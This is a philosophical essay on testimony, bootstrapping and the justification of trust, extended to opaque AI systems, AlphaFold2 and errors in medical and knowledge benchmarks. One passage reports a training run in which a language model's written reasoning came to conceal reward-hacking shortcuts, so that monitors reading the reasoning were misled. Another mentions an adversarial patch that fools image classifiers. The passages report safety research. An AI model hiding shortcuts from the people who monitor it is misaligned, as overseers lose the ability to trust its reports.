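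| What the reader does | Accurate newspaper | Careless hoaxer | Careful hoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes Monday's report and ticks it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compares Monday's report with Thursday's | 90% | 33% | 100% |
| Walks to the river and compares Monday's report with what she sees | 95% | 33% | 33% |

Comparing the two articles uses only the newspaper's own reports, but unlike ticking, it is a real test, because a careless hoaxer would usually fail it. It can't expose a careful hoaxer, who passes slightly more often than an honest newspaper does. To detect a careful hoaxer, she has to go to the river.

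Checks on perception are more like comparing the articles than like ticking them. The man at the window can walk closer to the goldfinch, hear it sing and watch it fly away, and any of these checks could have turned out differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Goldman argued similarly that if vision were randomly unreliable, people would have masses of inconsistent beliefs and would stop thinking it reliable. If it misled them systematically, they might never notice. So people have better evidence that their eyesight is reliable than Roxanne has for her gauge, but they can't rule out a consistent illusion by looking harder.

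Titelbaum's explanation of what is wrong with bootstrapping fits these cases. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if the investigator isn't justified in believing the conclusion when she starts, knows that she will find no evidence against it, and knows that she will end up justified in believing it if it is true. He argues that, apart from a few special cases such as those involving memory loss, no correct theory of justification allows such investigations. In his example, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has had none. Even if every story is true, the king has learned nothing about the jester's love life. Shogenji's hearer was in a better position than the king, because a bare roof would have counted against her informants.

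### Cohen and Bergmann on harmful circles

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that bootstrapping is a problem not only for reliabilism but for any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge even if she doesn't know the source is reliable. Such theories, he argued, make it too easy to learn that a source is reliable. McBride (2017), in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, discusses one of Cohen's examples. Cohen's son wants a red table but worries that the one in the shop may be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. This reasoning shouldn't settle the boy's worry.

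Requiring knowledge of reliability also creates a problem. If the reader must know that her newspaper is reliable *before* she can learn anything from it, she needs another source to vouch for it, and she will run out of sources as the traveller ran out of people to vouch for Carly. James Van Cleve concludes that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. A coherentist could say that the reader comes to know the news and the newspaper's reliability at the same time, once her beliefs fit together well enough. Van Cleve answers that she would still reach this knowledge by the same steps, so it would be just as easy to get.

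Michael Bergmann thinks a circle is harmless if the person neither seriously doubts the source nor ought to. Bondy and Delaplante (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, quote his example of a juror who doubts whether a witness called Hank is trustworthy, but declares the matter settled on hearing that Hank has claimed to be trustworthy. Bergmann thinks this circle is harmful because the juror already doubted Hank.

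Bondy and Delaplante don't think that doubt makes this difference. A circular argument for a reliable source looks exactly like one for a crystal ball, so neither gives anyone a reason to believe its conclusion. They compare relying on such an argument to smelling milk when you have a cold to find out whether it is still good. Sour milk would smell the same to you as good milk, whether or not you were worried about it.

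As the Internet Encyclopedia points out, Roxanne's case is awkward for Bergmann too, because she has no doubts about her gauge and merely lacks evidence. He could answer that she *ought* to suspend judgement about a gauge she knows nothing about. But the lost traveller knows nothing about the passer-by either, and if she ought to suspend judgement about him, she has no right to trust him by default. An anti-reductionist who gives this answer has to explain how a stranger differs from a gauge.

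### Trust without evidence

Reid would have pointed to human nature, since he thought people naturally speak the truth and believe each other. He also saw that people can't prove their faculties reliable by trusting them, which he compared to settling whether a man is honest by asking him. Trust in our faculties therefore has to begin without proof, and Reid thought trust in other people does too.

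Tyler Burge gave a different reason in a 1993 article. If a hearer can understand a statement, it probably came from a rational speaker, and rational speakers tend to say what is true unless something interferes. Burge concluded that the hearer may accept the statement unless she has a stronger reason not to. He compared this with memory. Someone working through a long proof relies on her memory of the earlier lines, but she doesn't add "my memory is reliable" to her premises. In *On the Rationality of our Response to Testimony*, Faulkner (2002) quotes Burge as saying that people presume credibility when they read "books, signs, or newspapers". Faulkner objects that people don't presume it of every newspaper and have learned from experience which ones to believe.

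In *What's Wrong With Testimony?*, Graham separates two versions of default trust. On the internalist version, understanding what a speaker asserts always gives the hearer some justification for believing it, even if speakers are unreliable. On the reliabilist version, it does so only if, in normal conditions, hearers usually understand correctly and speakers usually say true things. Graham once defended a weak form of the internalist version but now prefers the reliabilist one. He thinks people are reliable enough because parents want their children to know the truth, people who work together need accurate information, and anyone who wants to influence others needs a good reputation.

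The hearer doesn't have to know any of this. On the reliabilist version, the lost traveller is justified in believing the passer-by if people's directions are in fact usually right and she has no reason for doubt. It doesn't matter that she can't prove the directions are reliable, just as it doesn't matter that she can't prove her eyes are. This account is much simpler than any argument from her record of past checks. But Roxanne's gauge was also reliable, so the account doesn't explain why Roxanne can't learn that the gauge is reliable by trusting it.

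One explanation is Crispin Wright's theory of entitlement, which holds that people may take the reliability of their basic sources for granted, without evidence, because no inquiry could begin otherwise. On this view, a circular argument for the reliability of perception is useless because it relies on the assumption it is supposed to justify. If testimony is also a basic source, a hearer may take its reliability for granted too, whereas trusting a fuel gauge requires evidence. Duncan Pritchard objects that Wright has shown only that it is practical to rely on these sources, which doesn't make them any more likely to be right.

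### Bent sticks and liars

Unlike eyes, which work by the laws of physics, speakers can choose to deceive. Graham replies that this makes testimony different from perception but doesn't show that it needs independent support. Descartes and others believed that the laws of nature continue only because God chooses to sustain them. If they were right, the reliability of eyesight also depends on a choice, but nobody would conclude that people need evidence of God's intentions before they believe their eyes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people with free will can still behave in regular ways, as when most of them freely give the right directions.

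These are good answers to the claim that choice rules out default trust. But choice also makes errors harder to learn from. A straight stick half under water looks bent every time, so people learn to allow for it. A liar can notice what his hearers have learned to allow for and change his story. He can also save his lies for matters that nobody will check, whereas the stick looks bent whether or not anyone checks. So a hearer's past checks may be weaker evidence about speakers than about her own eyes, even if both have been right equally often.

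### Is default trust gullible?

Fricker argues that a hearer who believes people without assessing their trustworthiness is gullible. *Testimony and inferential justification* (Rudy-Hiller, 2024) lists Lackey and Pritchard among others who share this worry. They think it is bad practice to treat a claim as a reason for belief just because someone has said it.

Graham answers that assessing a speaker can mean several things. A hearer might look for positive reasons to trust him, watch his manner for signs of lying, or take account of any reasons she has for doubt (defeaters). Under default trust, she doesn't have to find positive reasons, but she must never ignore defeaters. Graham thinks a rule about watching people's manner would fit the spirit of default trust, but he doubts anyone needs to follow it, since people are so bad at spotting lies that way.

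Some critics reply that hearers have reasons for doubt so often that the default is worthless. Graham doubts this, because most people rarely lie, and when they do it is usually to be polite. Few people spend much time with the dishonest salesmen who come readily to mind. He admits that he knows of no study that measures how often hearers have reasons for doubt.

In ordinary cases it is hard to tell default trust from trust based on reasons. Faulkner imagines a patient who stops believing a doctor's diagnosis after learning that the doctor made up his qualifications. Faulkner takes this to show that the qualifications had been part of the patient's reason for believing the diagnosis. A defender of default trust can say that the patient trusted the doctor by default until he acquired a defeater. The patient would behave the same way on either account, and both may be partly true. Graham points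 out that a belief can have more than one justification. For example, a person can know that she has a headache because she feels it and also because she sees herself grimace in the mirror.

The two accounts differ about hearers who know too little to have any doubts. Suppose half the men offering directions outside a station are touts who send travellers the long way round, past a hotel that pays them. A local who has seen the touts at work has a defeater, but a newcomer doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a default rule doesn't require her to look for one. A reductionist would say she should ask why a man might be waiting there to give directions. Defeaters protect experienced hearers well, but a newcomer may acquire hers only after someone has misled her.

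### What a doubtful hearer can do

On the reliabilist version of default trust, the newcomer may not be justified in believing the touts, because directions given outside this station are so often wrong. A traveller outside an honest station is justified, although she has no more evidence than the newcomer and both feel equally sure. If either starts to wonder whether the men are reliable, the reliabilist can say only that believing them is justified if they are. Alston later made a similar complaint about his own defence of circular arguments. He said that telling people they can show a source to be reliable *if* it is reliable "is to offer a stone instead of bread", because the same is true of crystal-ball gazing.

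Graham and other defenders of default trust can reply that their view already allows for doubt. If the newcomer notices that everyone's directions lead past the same hotel, she has a defeater and should stop believing the touts. Merely wondering whether strangers can ever be trusted doesn't give her a defeater, so she may go on believing them. This is sensible advice about when to stop trusting people, but it doesn't cover how to start again. To answer a real doubt about the touts, she needs evidence that doesn't come from them. She could follow the directions and see where they lead, or ask someone unconnected with the hotel.

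The reliabilist also faces the reference class problem because, as Alston notes, one belief can belong to several types that may not be equally reliable. A tout's directions are an example of testimony, of directions from a stranger, and of directions given outside this station. If testimony in general is reliable but directions given outside this station are not, the newcomer is justified when the reliabilist classifies the directions as testimony, but not when he classifies them by the station. A hearer who keeps a record of checks has to choose a class herself. Reliabilism doesn't require her to choose, but it makes her justification depend on a classification, and on rates of truth, that she may never know.

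## Can a record of success justify trust in an AI system that cannot show its reasons?

A traveller who doubts a tout can ask him how he knows the way. But suppose she photographs a mole on her shoulder and an app labels it "harmless". The app uses a deep learning model, a mathematical function with millions of numbers that a computer adjusted until the outputs mostly matched the labels on a set of photographs. Neither she nor the company's engineers can say why her photograph produced this verdict. The company can offer her only the model's record, for example that it agreed with the laboratory on 95% of 2,000 earlier photographs.

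### What it means to show no reasons

The simplest case is a system that gives no explanation. The mole app displays a verdict and nothing else.

In other cases an explanation exists but nobody can use it. The company could print every number in the model and every multiplication that led from the photograph to the verdict, and an engineer who read the printout would still not know which features of the mole mattered. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result, and essentially opaque to someone who can't know it all. Boge and Paul Grünke added fundamental opacity, which means that no one can know it all. The traveller can study a process that is opaque only to her, or ask an engineer about it, but she has nobody to ask about a fundamentally opaque one.

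A system may also give reasoning that leaves out what produced the answer. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how this reasoning became less informative during a training run at Google. A penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a high mark without doing the task) had accidentally been applied to the written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that shortcuts were becoming less common.

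The run was small and didn't feed into any product. But in a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

### A proof that needs no reputation

Some answers include enough information to check them. If a stranger tells the traveller that 8,051 isn't a prime number, she needs some reason to trust him. If he adds that it is 83 times 97, she can multiply the two numbers herself and no longer needs to trust him.

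In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. It says that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. This isn't true of the determinant, a similar-looking quantity. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic.

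When a check is as strict as Lean's, the author's record hardly matters. Suppose only one in a hundred of an author's proofs is sound, and Lean accepts one in a million unsound proofs. If Lean accepts one of the author's proofs, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 that it is sound. If a referee who approves a fifth of unsound proofs had accepted it instead, the chance that it was sound would be only about 5%, and the author's record would matter much more.

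Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* argues that answers are fragile if nobody can survey the steps behind them, and that at the frontier of research somebody very skilled has to check them. The proof checker Lean reduces this work, but an expert must still confirm that the statement it checked is the one mathematicians care about. Most people will also learn from others that Lean accepted the proof and that Lean is reliable. They therefore still depend on testimony, but about a program that many people use and test rather than about the proof's author.

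### Duede's case against track records

The mole app's verdict has no such check. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks whether past success alone could justify belief in a deep learning model. He calls this kind of support "brute inductive" and argues that neither a general nor a specific version of it works.

The general version appeals to the record of deep learning across science. Duede objects that nobody knows this record, because scientists don't publish their failed attempts to train a model. He adds that other people's failures shouldn't count for or against a model that works. He is right about both, but "all deep learning" is a very broad reference class. A narrower one might be skin apps that passed a similar test and then went into use in other hospitals. If 45 of 50 such apps had stayed as accurate as in the test, that would be good evidence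 about the next one, even if no one had examined how any of them worked.

The specific version appeals to the record of the model itself on examples that its makers kept out of the training. Duede's objection to this has several parts:

1. A test score is evidence about new cases only if they come from the same source as the test cases.
2. Training can produce many models that score equally well on the test but behave differently in use.
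3. Real data often contain a great many rare cases, and a test can't include them all.
4. To tell which model they have, and where it will fail, scientists would need to understand how it works inside, and they don't.
5. Therefore a test score alone cannot justify the belief that the model is reliable.

The first premise raises the same problem the traveller had with unchecked topics. Her 2,000 photographs let her estimate the app's accuracy to within about one percentage point, but only for similar photographs.

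The second premise, for which Duede cites work by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, restates the hypothesis of the traveller's brother. Suppose the test photographs came from one clinic, where doctors lay a small ruler beside any mole that worries them. One model has learned to respond to the mole and another to the ruler. Both score 95%, and testing them on ten thousand more photographs from the same clinic would not show which is which. There is no ruler on the traveller's shoulder, so the second model will call almost anything there harmless.

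Duede supports the third premise by appealing to fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. These make it hard to test predictions of sizes, such as flood heights, because one enormous error can outweigh a thousand good predictions. They matter less when an answer is either right or wrong. Each verdict on a photograph scores 1 or 0, however odd the photograph is, so the arithmetic for a random sample of reports still applies. But a test can still easily miss a particular kind of failure. If a dangerous kind of mole appears in one photograph in 10,000, a test of 2,000 photographs has an 82% chance of containing none, while about a hundred in a million users will have one.

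The fourth premise seems too strong. Engineers could expose the model that relies on rulers by testing it at a second clinic, without understanding any of its numbers. But they would first have to suspect that something about the first clinic mattered, which requires knowing about clinics and cameras. So Duede is right that a test score alone isn't enough, but more varied tests can supply much of what is missing, and those are inductive too. He assumes that scientists can be justified in believing these models, and concludes that philosophers haven't yet described how.

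### Thermometers, simulations and mathematicians

People trust thermometers without checking each reading, and most couldn't explain how they work. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids long before anyone understood the chemistry, and Galileo kept improving his telescopes without an adequate theory of lenses. Duede accepts this kind of trust because a physical process connects the instrument's reading to the world. Mercury expands when it gets warm, whatever anyone believes about it. Once careful tests have shown where such an instrument works, its users can rely on the physical process without understanding it. He argues that a deep learning model has no such direct connection, since its output depends only on the learned function and the input.

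But the mole did cause the photograph, and people presumably came to trust early telescopes by induction from past success, after pointing them at towers and ships that they could later see up close. A better reason for treating thermometers differently is that they respond smoothly to a single quantity, so one that is right at 10 degrees and at 20 will be nearly right at 15. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 quantities, and a small change in some of them can reverse the verdict, so good results on some photographs guarantee little about others. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) describes how Tom Brown and colleagues printed a small, brightly coloured patch that led image classifiers to label almost any scene containing it a toaster.

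Duede's other kind of instrument depends on theory. A computer simulation of a double pendulum, for example, applies known equations by known methods, and a person with enough time could do the same calculations on paper. That person could also do a deep learning model's calculations on paper, but wouldn't know what rules about moles they amounted to, or whether there were any.

Human experts can usually give what Duede calls first-order reasons, which are the evidence for a claim and the reasoning from that evidence to the claim. A physicist who can't follow a proof may rely on higher-order reasons instead, such as the mathematician's standing and the approval of referees. Duede thinks this is acceptable only because somebody can follow the proof. He quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote that "[t]he chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere" and held that it must end with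 someone who has the evidence. With the mole app, the chain ends at a function that nobody can evaluate.

An answer given without reasons does differ from a proof that can be checked, but requiring all experts to give checkable reasons would exclude a good deal of human skill. A doctor who has seen thousands of moles may find one suspicious before she can say why, and a colleague who orders a biopsy because of her hunch is relying on her record.

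### Koskinen and Peters on who can answer for a machine

Koskinen's objection concerns people more than tests. In a modern research team, no member can check everything the others do, so the work depends on trust. Koskinen follows Annette Baier in distinguishing trust from reliance: a colleague who fakes data betrays you, while a rope that snaps only disappoints you. We can trust only someone who can answer for their actions. Until now, scientists could use instruments they didn't understand without difficulty, because they could trust the people who built and understood them. If an instrument is opaque even to its builders, scientists depend on something that can't be responsible, and no one knows enough to take informed responsibility for it.

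Koskinen worries particularly about the value judgements built into an instrument. A mole classifier, for example, has to balance the risk of missing a cancer against the risk of sending healthy people for surgery. A colleague who chose that balance could defend it, but if training produced it, perhaps nobody chose it.

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that simpler, fully transparent models often perform just as well, so scientists can often avoid the problem. Where they can't, he thinks Koskinen asks too much of anyone who takes responsibility. Parents are responsible for the damage done by a three-year-old, whose brain is far more complex than any AI system. Likewise, developers can take responsibility for a model they design, monitor and control, even if they can't follow its workings.

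The example shows that people can owe compensation for what they don't understand, but not that their liability is a reason for belief. If the boy says there is a wolf in the garden, nobody will find it more credible because his parents would pay for a broken window. Koskinen made a similar distinction in her 2024 reply, saying that developers can be morally and legally responsible for tools even when they cannot take informed epistemic responsibility for them.

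Peters's stronger argument is that researchers don't fully know what goes on in their own heads, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. If we could trust only what somebody fully understands, we couldn't trust any scientist. Koskinen answered that scientists can at least state publicly what others need to judge their conclusions. In his second reply, *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She highlights the plaques, mentions her training on thousands of scans, and says her previous classifications have been highly accurate. Peters thinks software can in principle offer the same for an opaque model.

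Two of the neuroradiologist's three reasons are about her past. Only the plaques concern this patient, and that is the reason the software has to match. Common methods estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the output. Duede objects that this is guesswork about behaviour, whereas a scientist who wants an expert's reasons can ask for them. But the expert's answer is more testimony, this time about her own mind. Engineers can test the software in a way that no one can test the neuroradiologist, by blotting out the plaques in the scan, running the model again and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Peters lists several such experiments and says that developers earn trust by combining them, since none is foolproof and current methods still need much improvement. Despite his doubts, Duede also ends by placing his hopes in experiments on models, so his view is closer to Peters's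 than it first appears.

### AlphaFold2 and the unpublished structures

Ortmann, in *Of opaque oracles*, answers Koskinen with a case from biology. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape by experiment can take a laboratory months or years. AlphaFold2, a deep learning system from Google's DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. Ortmann argues that scientists need good empirical evidence that AlphaFold2 is reliable for this task, and researchers they can trust to have gathered that evidence properly, but that they needn't trust AlphaFold2 in Koskinen's sense.

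The main evidence came from the CASP contest, which John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded in 1994. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published, and ask entrants to predict the shapes from the sequences alone. According to The Decoder, a news site, AlphaFold2 predicted 70 of nearly 100 structures as accurately as experimental methods in the 2020 contest. AlQuraishi reports in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. He adds that the researchers whose own work it made partly obsolete agreed most widely on its importance. People seldom exaggerate a rival's success, so their agreement is stronger evidence than DeepMind's own account would be.

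This was a much better test than most human speakers face. DeepMind couldn't choose easy questions, as the forecasting agency did, and AlphaFold2 couldn't have learned the answers in training because nobody had published them. It also couldn't have guessed a whole protein's shape by luck. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, even argue that the best explanation for such success is that the system accurately represents critical features of proteins.

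If the proteins had been a random sample, 70 successes in 100 would put the rate for all proteins between about 60% and 78%. But the contest included only proteins whose shapes some laboratory had managed to find, which left out those that defeat every experiment. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that scientists mostly don't test the predictions, but use them at face value in further modelling, for instance in the search for drugs, and experiment much later. If a drug then works, that is some confirmation of the predicted shape, as the snowy roof was of the reports about Maine. A drug's failure is weaker evidence against the shape, since drugs fail for many other reasons.

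Zakharova concludes that AlphaFold's predictions can count as scientific knowledge, though nobody understands how the system makes them, because the scientific community has built them into its work. Song (2026) likewise traces AlphaFold's reliability to its ties with other scientific products and communities. Those ties may explain how scientists learn which predictions to believe, but whether a prediction is right still depends on the protein. Many scientists also seem to treat the predictions as suggestions. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a critical blog, cites a survey by Hill and Stein in which only 6% of structural biologists usually or always trusted AlphaFold's results.

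Ortmann's defence moves the trust from the system to its testers. That seems right, and it suits CASP, whose organisers had no stake in who won. But a biologist who wasn't there knows about the contest from reports, so the circle remains under the strict rules. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) makes a different objection, that reliability may be enough for knowledge but science also aims at understanding. When a human expert understands something, at least one member of the community understands it, and others can question and contest that person. The paper adds that people should keep making their own checks for as long as they can't confirm the reliability and aims of AI systems without using AI.

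### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a general theory of this kind in 2018. Their computational reliabilism applies ordinary reliabilism to beliefs based on a computer's results, so these beliefs can be justified without anyone seeing inside the computer. Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning, and in the title of *Beyond transparency* (2025) he calls it an "externalist epistemology of algorithms".

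Roxanne's reliable fuel gauge would seem to pass this standard, though she had no evidence about it. But Durán and Formanek also ask for reasons to think the process reliable, and name four sources of them. For the mole app these might be:

- *Verification and validation*: engineers confirm that the software does what they designed it to do, and that its verdicts match laboratory results.
- *Robustness analysis*: they change the lighting or the camera and see whether the verdicts hold.
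- *A history of successes and failures*: clinics keep count of how the app has done in use.
- *Expert knowledge*: dermatologists judge whether the design and the results make sense.

Koskinen grants that this describes well how scientists use opaque systems, but objects that it treats trust as mere reliance and leaves out who is responsible. That objection would not trouble Baron (2025), who argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that the kinds of trust that suit AI don't need explanations. Ning Fan replied that opacity makes a system unfit for trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron, who requires only a "sound inductive basis". Most of the difficulty is in telling whether that basis is sound, as the example of the clinic with the rulers showed.

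Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea but find two gaps in it. One is that a computer's output isn't yet anybody's belief. They describe a rescue robot whose screen might label an object "door, 100%". A newcomer may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's weaknesses looks again. The same output leads to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in the other, so we have to assess the reliability of the person and the computer together.

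The theory also doesn't specify how reliable a system must be. Schmidt and Blatt think this depends on what is at stake. Suppose missing a melanoma is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The traveller should skip the biopsy only if the chance that "harmless" is wrong is below about 0.5%. That limit would be far stricter than necessary for an app that names garden birds.

An ordinary user can't carry out a robustness analysis, so Schmidt and Blatt think she should mainly rely on certification, in which independent experts examine the system on everyone's behalf. This is sensible, but it means that all four sources reach her as testimony. The certifier can use computational reliabilism to decide what to look for, but the theory gives the traveller a reason to believe the app only if she already has a reason to believe the certifier.

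### Shame, reputation and retraining

Anyone who trusts what strangers say by default, but not what fuel gauges show, has to explain the difference. In *The Testimony Gap* (2025), Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady argue that to assert something is to make oneself answerable for it, and that machines can't be answerable for anything. They conclude that a machine's output can justify a belief only if some person accepts responsibility for that output.

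That conclusion seems too strong, because tree rings can justify the belief that a summer was dry, and nobody is responsible for tree rings. But the premise gives defenders of default trust a reason to treat the app as they would the gauge. A passer-by who sends the traveller the wrong way may have to answer for it. If the app can't be held responsible in this way, its verdict is evidence, like a tree ring, and its user needs some grounds for taking it as a sign that the mole is harmless.

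The supports that people have for one another's word carry over unevenly.

| Support | With a human doctor | With the mole app |
|---|---|---|
| Shared nature | The patient can guess at the doctor's motives from her own | Her own motives are no guide to what training has produced |
| Reputation | Colleagues and patients know the doctor by name for decades | The company has a reputation, but it can replace the model overnight |
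| Penalties | A patient can sue, and a regulator can end the doctor's career | A patient can sue the company, and engineers can retrain the model |
| Giving reasons | The doctor can describe the mole's edge and answer questions | Software can highlight parts of the photograph, and engineers can alter them and run the model again |

Every copy of the app works the same way, which gives the traveller a basis for trust that doesn't depend on a shared nature. Engineers can test one fixed model on thousands of photographs in an afternoon, and she can then use exactly the model they tested. No doctor could offer her that consistency, since tiredness and grudges can affect a doctor's judgment. But every copy also makes the same mistakes, so getting the same verdict on a friend's phone is no further evidence that it is right.

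Her record of the app's accuracy also becomes weaker evidence whenever the company updates the app. Suppose each version's accuracy typically differs from the average by three percentage points. By the formula for predicting a new topic, even if she knew one version's accuracy exactly, her prediction for the next would typically be off by about 4.2 points.

Training can correct some of a model's errors, as penalties do for people, and it can go further because it can act on every answer that somebody marks. But it acts on what the marking detects, as Google's run showed. The brother's hypothesis therefore has a better basis for models than for people, since a model doesn't need to keep track of what each hearer can check. If graders can mark answers about trains but not about ancient history, training will improve the answers about trains, but it may leave those about history unchanged or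 favour whatever looks right to a grader. CASP is encouraging because AlphaFold2 succeeded on proteins that its training had not included, though laboratories can still check proteins of that kind.

Accountable developers can make up for some of this, since a company has the same reason to be careful as the doctor whose patients might ask for a second opinion. The company could make that reason visible by, for example, charging £5 for each verdict and promising £100,000 to anyone whose melanoma the app calls harmless. It would lose money if the app made that mistake more than once in 20,000 verdicts, so the promise is evidence that the company believes the true rate is lower. The traveller still has to ask how the company knows this and whether it would pay. The promise also gives the company no reason to worry about a missed melanoma that nobody traces back to the app.

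## What do accuracy tests of AI systems establish?

The mole app's 95% came from a test, as do most of the accuracy figures that companies give for their AI systems. In a test, somebody decides which answers are right and somebody compares thousands of the system's answers with them. Most people who read the score can't check the decision about which answers are right, even though the test looks like the outside check that hearers lack with most human testimony.

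### How a factual test works

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave fourteen language models four medical tests, including MedQA, which consists of questions from the United States medical licensing exam. The models took MedQA once with the answer choices and once without.

| Part of the test | Where it comes from | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,273 exam questions, each with four choices | The people who wrote them |
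| Answer key (the answers that count as correct) | The exam's recorded answers | The same people, and the research they had read |
| Grader, when the model sees the choices | A comparison of the model's letter with the key's | Nothing beyond the key |
| Grader, when it doesn't | Claude Sonnet 5, which judges whether the model's answer means the same as the key's | Another AI system |
| Score | The share of answers that match the key | Counting |
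| Human score, for comparison | Earlier research, which put experts at 87% | The researchers who reported it |

A score therefore measures agreement with the answer key. Under the strict rules, only someone who can answer the questions by her own observation could use the score as a direct check, and few questions in these tests can be answered that way.

### Errors in answer keys

MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, was for years the standard measure of what language models know. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of its questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contained an error. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they examined. They published a corrected sample, MMLU-Redux, which lets anyone test a model without most of these errors.

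If 6.5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 93.5%. A system that scores 97% must be matching some of the wrong answers, perhaps because its training data included the key or textbooks with the same errors.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions, and grading faults, such as a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Several of the wrong keys it found were for questions about depreciation and percentage growth, where the official solution added the same amount each year instead of compounding.

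Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from specialists, had a worse problem because its organisers kept only questions that the AI models of the time got wrong. A model also appears to get a question wrong when its answer is right but the answer key is wrong. If 5% of submitted questions had wrong keys and the models could answer 90% of the sound ones, the organisers would keep 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones out of every 1,000 submitted. About a third of the exam would then be faulty unless reviewers caught the errors. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research conflicted with about 29% of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology.

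In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam with outside experts and had AI models attempt each question eight times. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A revision could be as small as a notation fix, so these figures don't mean that most answers were wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer was wrong.

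Correcting wrong answer keys should raise scores, but some of the rise could also come from using models to find the faults. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a smaller example, a test of statistical reasoning whose makers reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and corrected two wrong keys. This method is an efficient way to find keys that the models disagree with, but it misses wrong keys that the models agree with because they make the same mistake. Such corrections can therefore only raise scores. Zhai and colleagues reduced the problem by having experts make the final decision on each question.

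Programs that recheck a test's answer key can also share its mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes errors shared by the process that generated a test's reference answers and the process that later replayed those answers, so the replay could not expose the errors.

Newer tests are checked more carefully. The contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) had to write out a full solution to each of their questions, and several found mistakes in their own answers by doing so. After the models had attempted the test, the contributors rechecked every question that no model had solved, which is where wrong answer keys collect.

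### Scores in late 2026

Nananukul and Kejriwal ran their four tests in September 2026. The fourteen models they tested didn't include the strongest ones of that autumn, so the best scores now are probably higher.

| Test | What it asks | Weakest and best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Cases from the US licensing exam | 67.5% to 94.7% | 87% |
| MedBullets | Practice cases for the same exam | 57.4% to 89.1% | No figure |
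| MedMCQA | Single facts from Indian medical entrance exams | 58.4% to 83.8% | 90% |
| PubMedQA | Whether a study's abstract supports a claim (yes, no or maybe) | 74.8% to 81.6% | 78% |

Even within medicine, the best models beat experts clearly on one test, narrowly on another, and not at all on a third. Every model scored between 5.5 and 16.2 points lower on MedBullets than on MedQA, although MedBullets imitates the exam that MedQA comes from. In law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best model it tested scored 90.5%.

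The best score on MedQA has risen by 34.5 points since 2022, but the best on PubMedQA was already 81.2% in 2023. This difference is more likely to reflect disagreement among careful readers about when to answer "maybe" than a halt in models' progress at reading abstracts, since the human experts matched the answer key only 78% of the time. If so, a better model could score only slightly higher on PubMedQA.

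The scores also depend heavily on the format. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices, the average score of twelve of the models, across the three tests that allow this, fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of the drop must come from questions that make no sense without the choices, such as "which of the following is true?" But all twelve models fell by at least about 24 points. The format matters because a patient who describes her symptoms doesn't supply four choices, one of which is correct.

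These tests are public, so the models may have seen the questions in training. To check, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. Even if memory explained that whole difference, it would add only about two points to the best model's total. However, this method would miss any questions that a model saw in training but can't reconstruct.

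### Which answers should the average cover?

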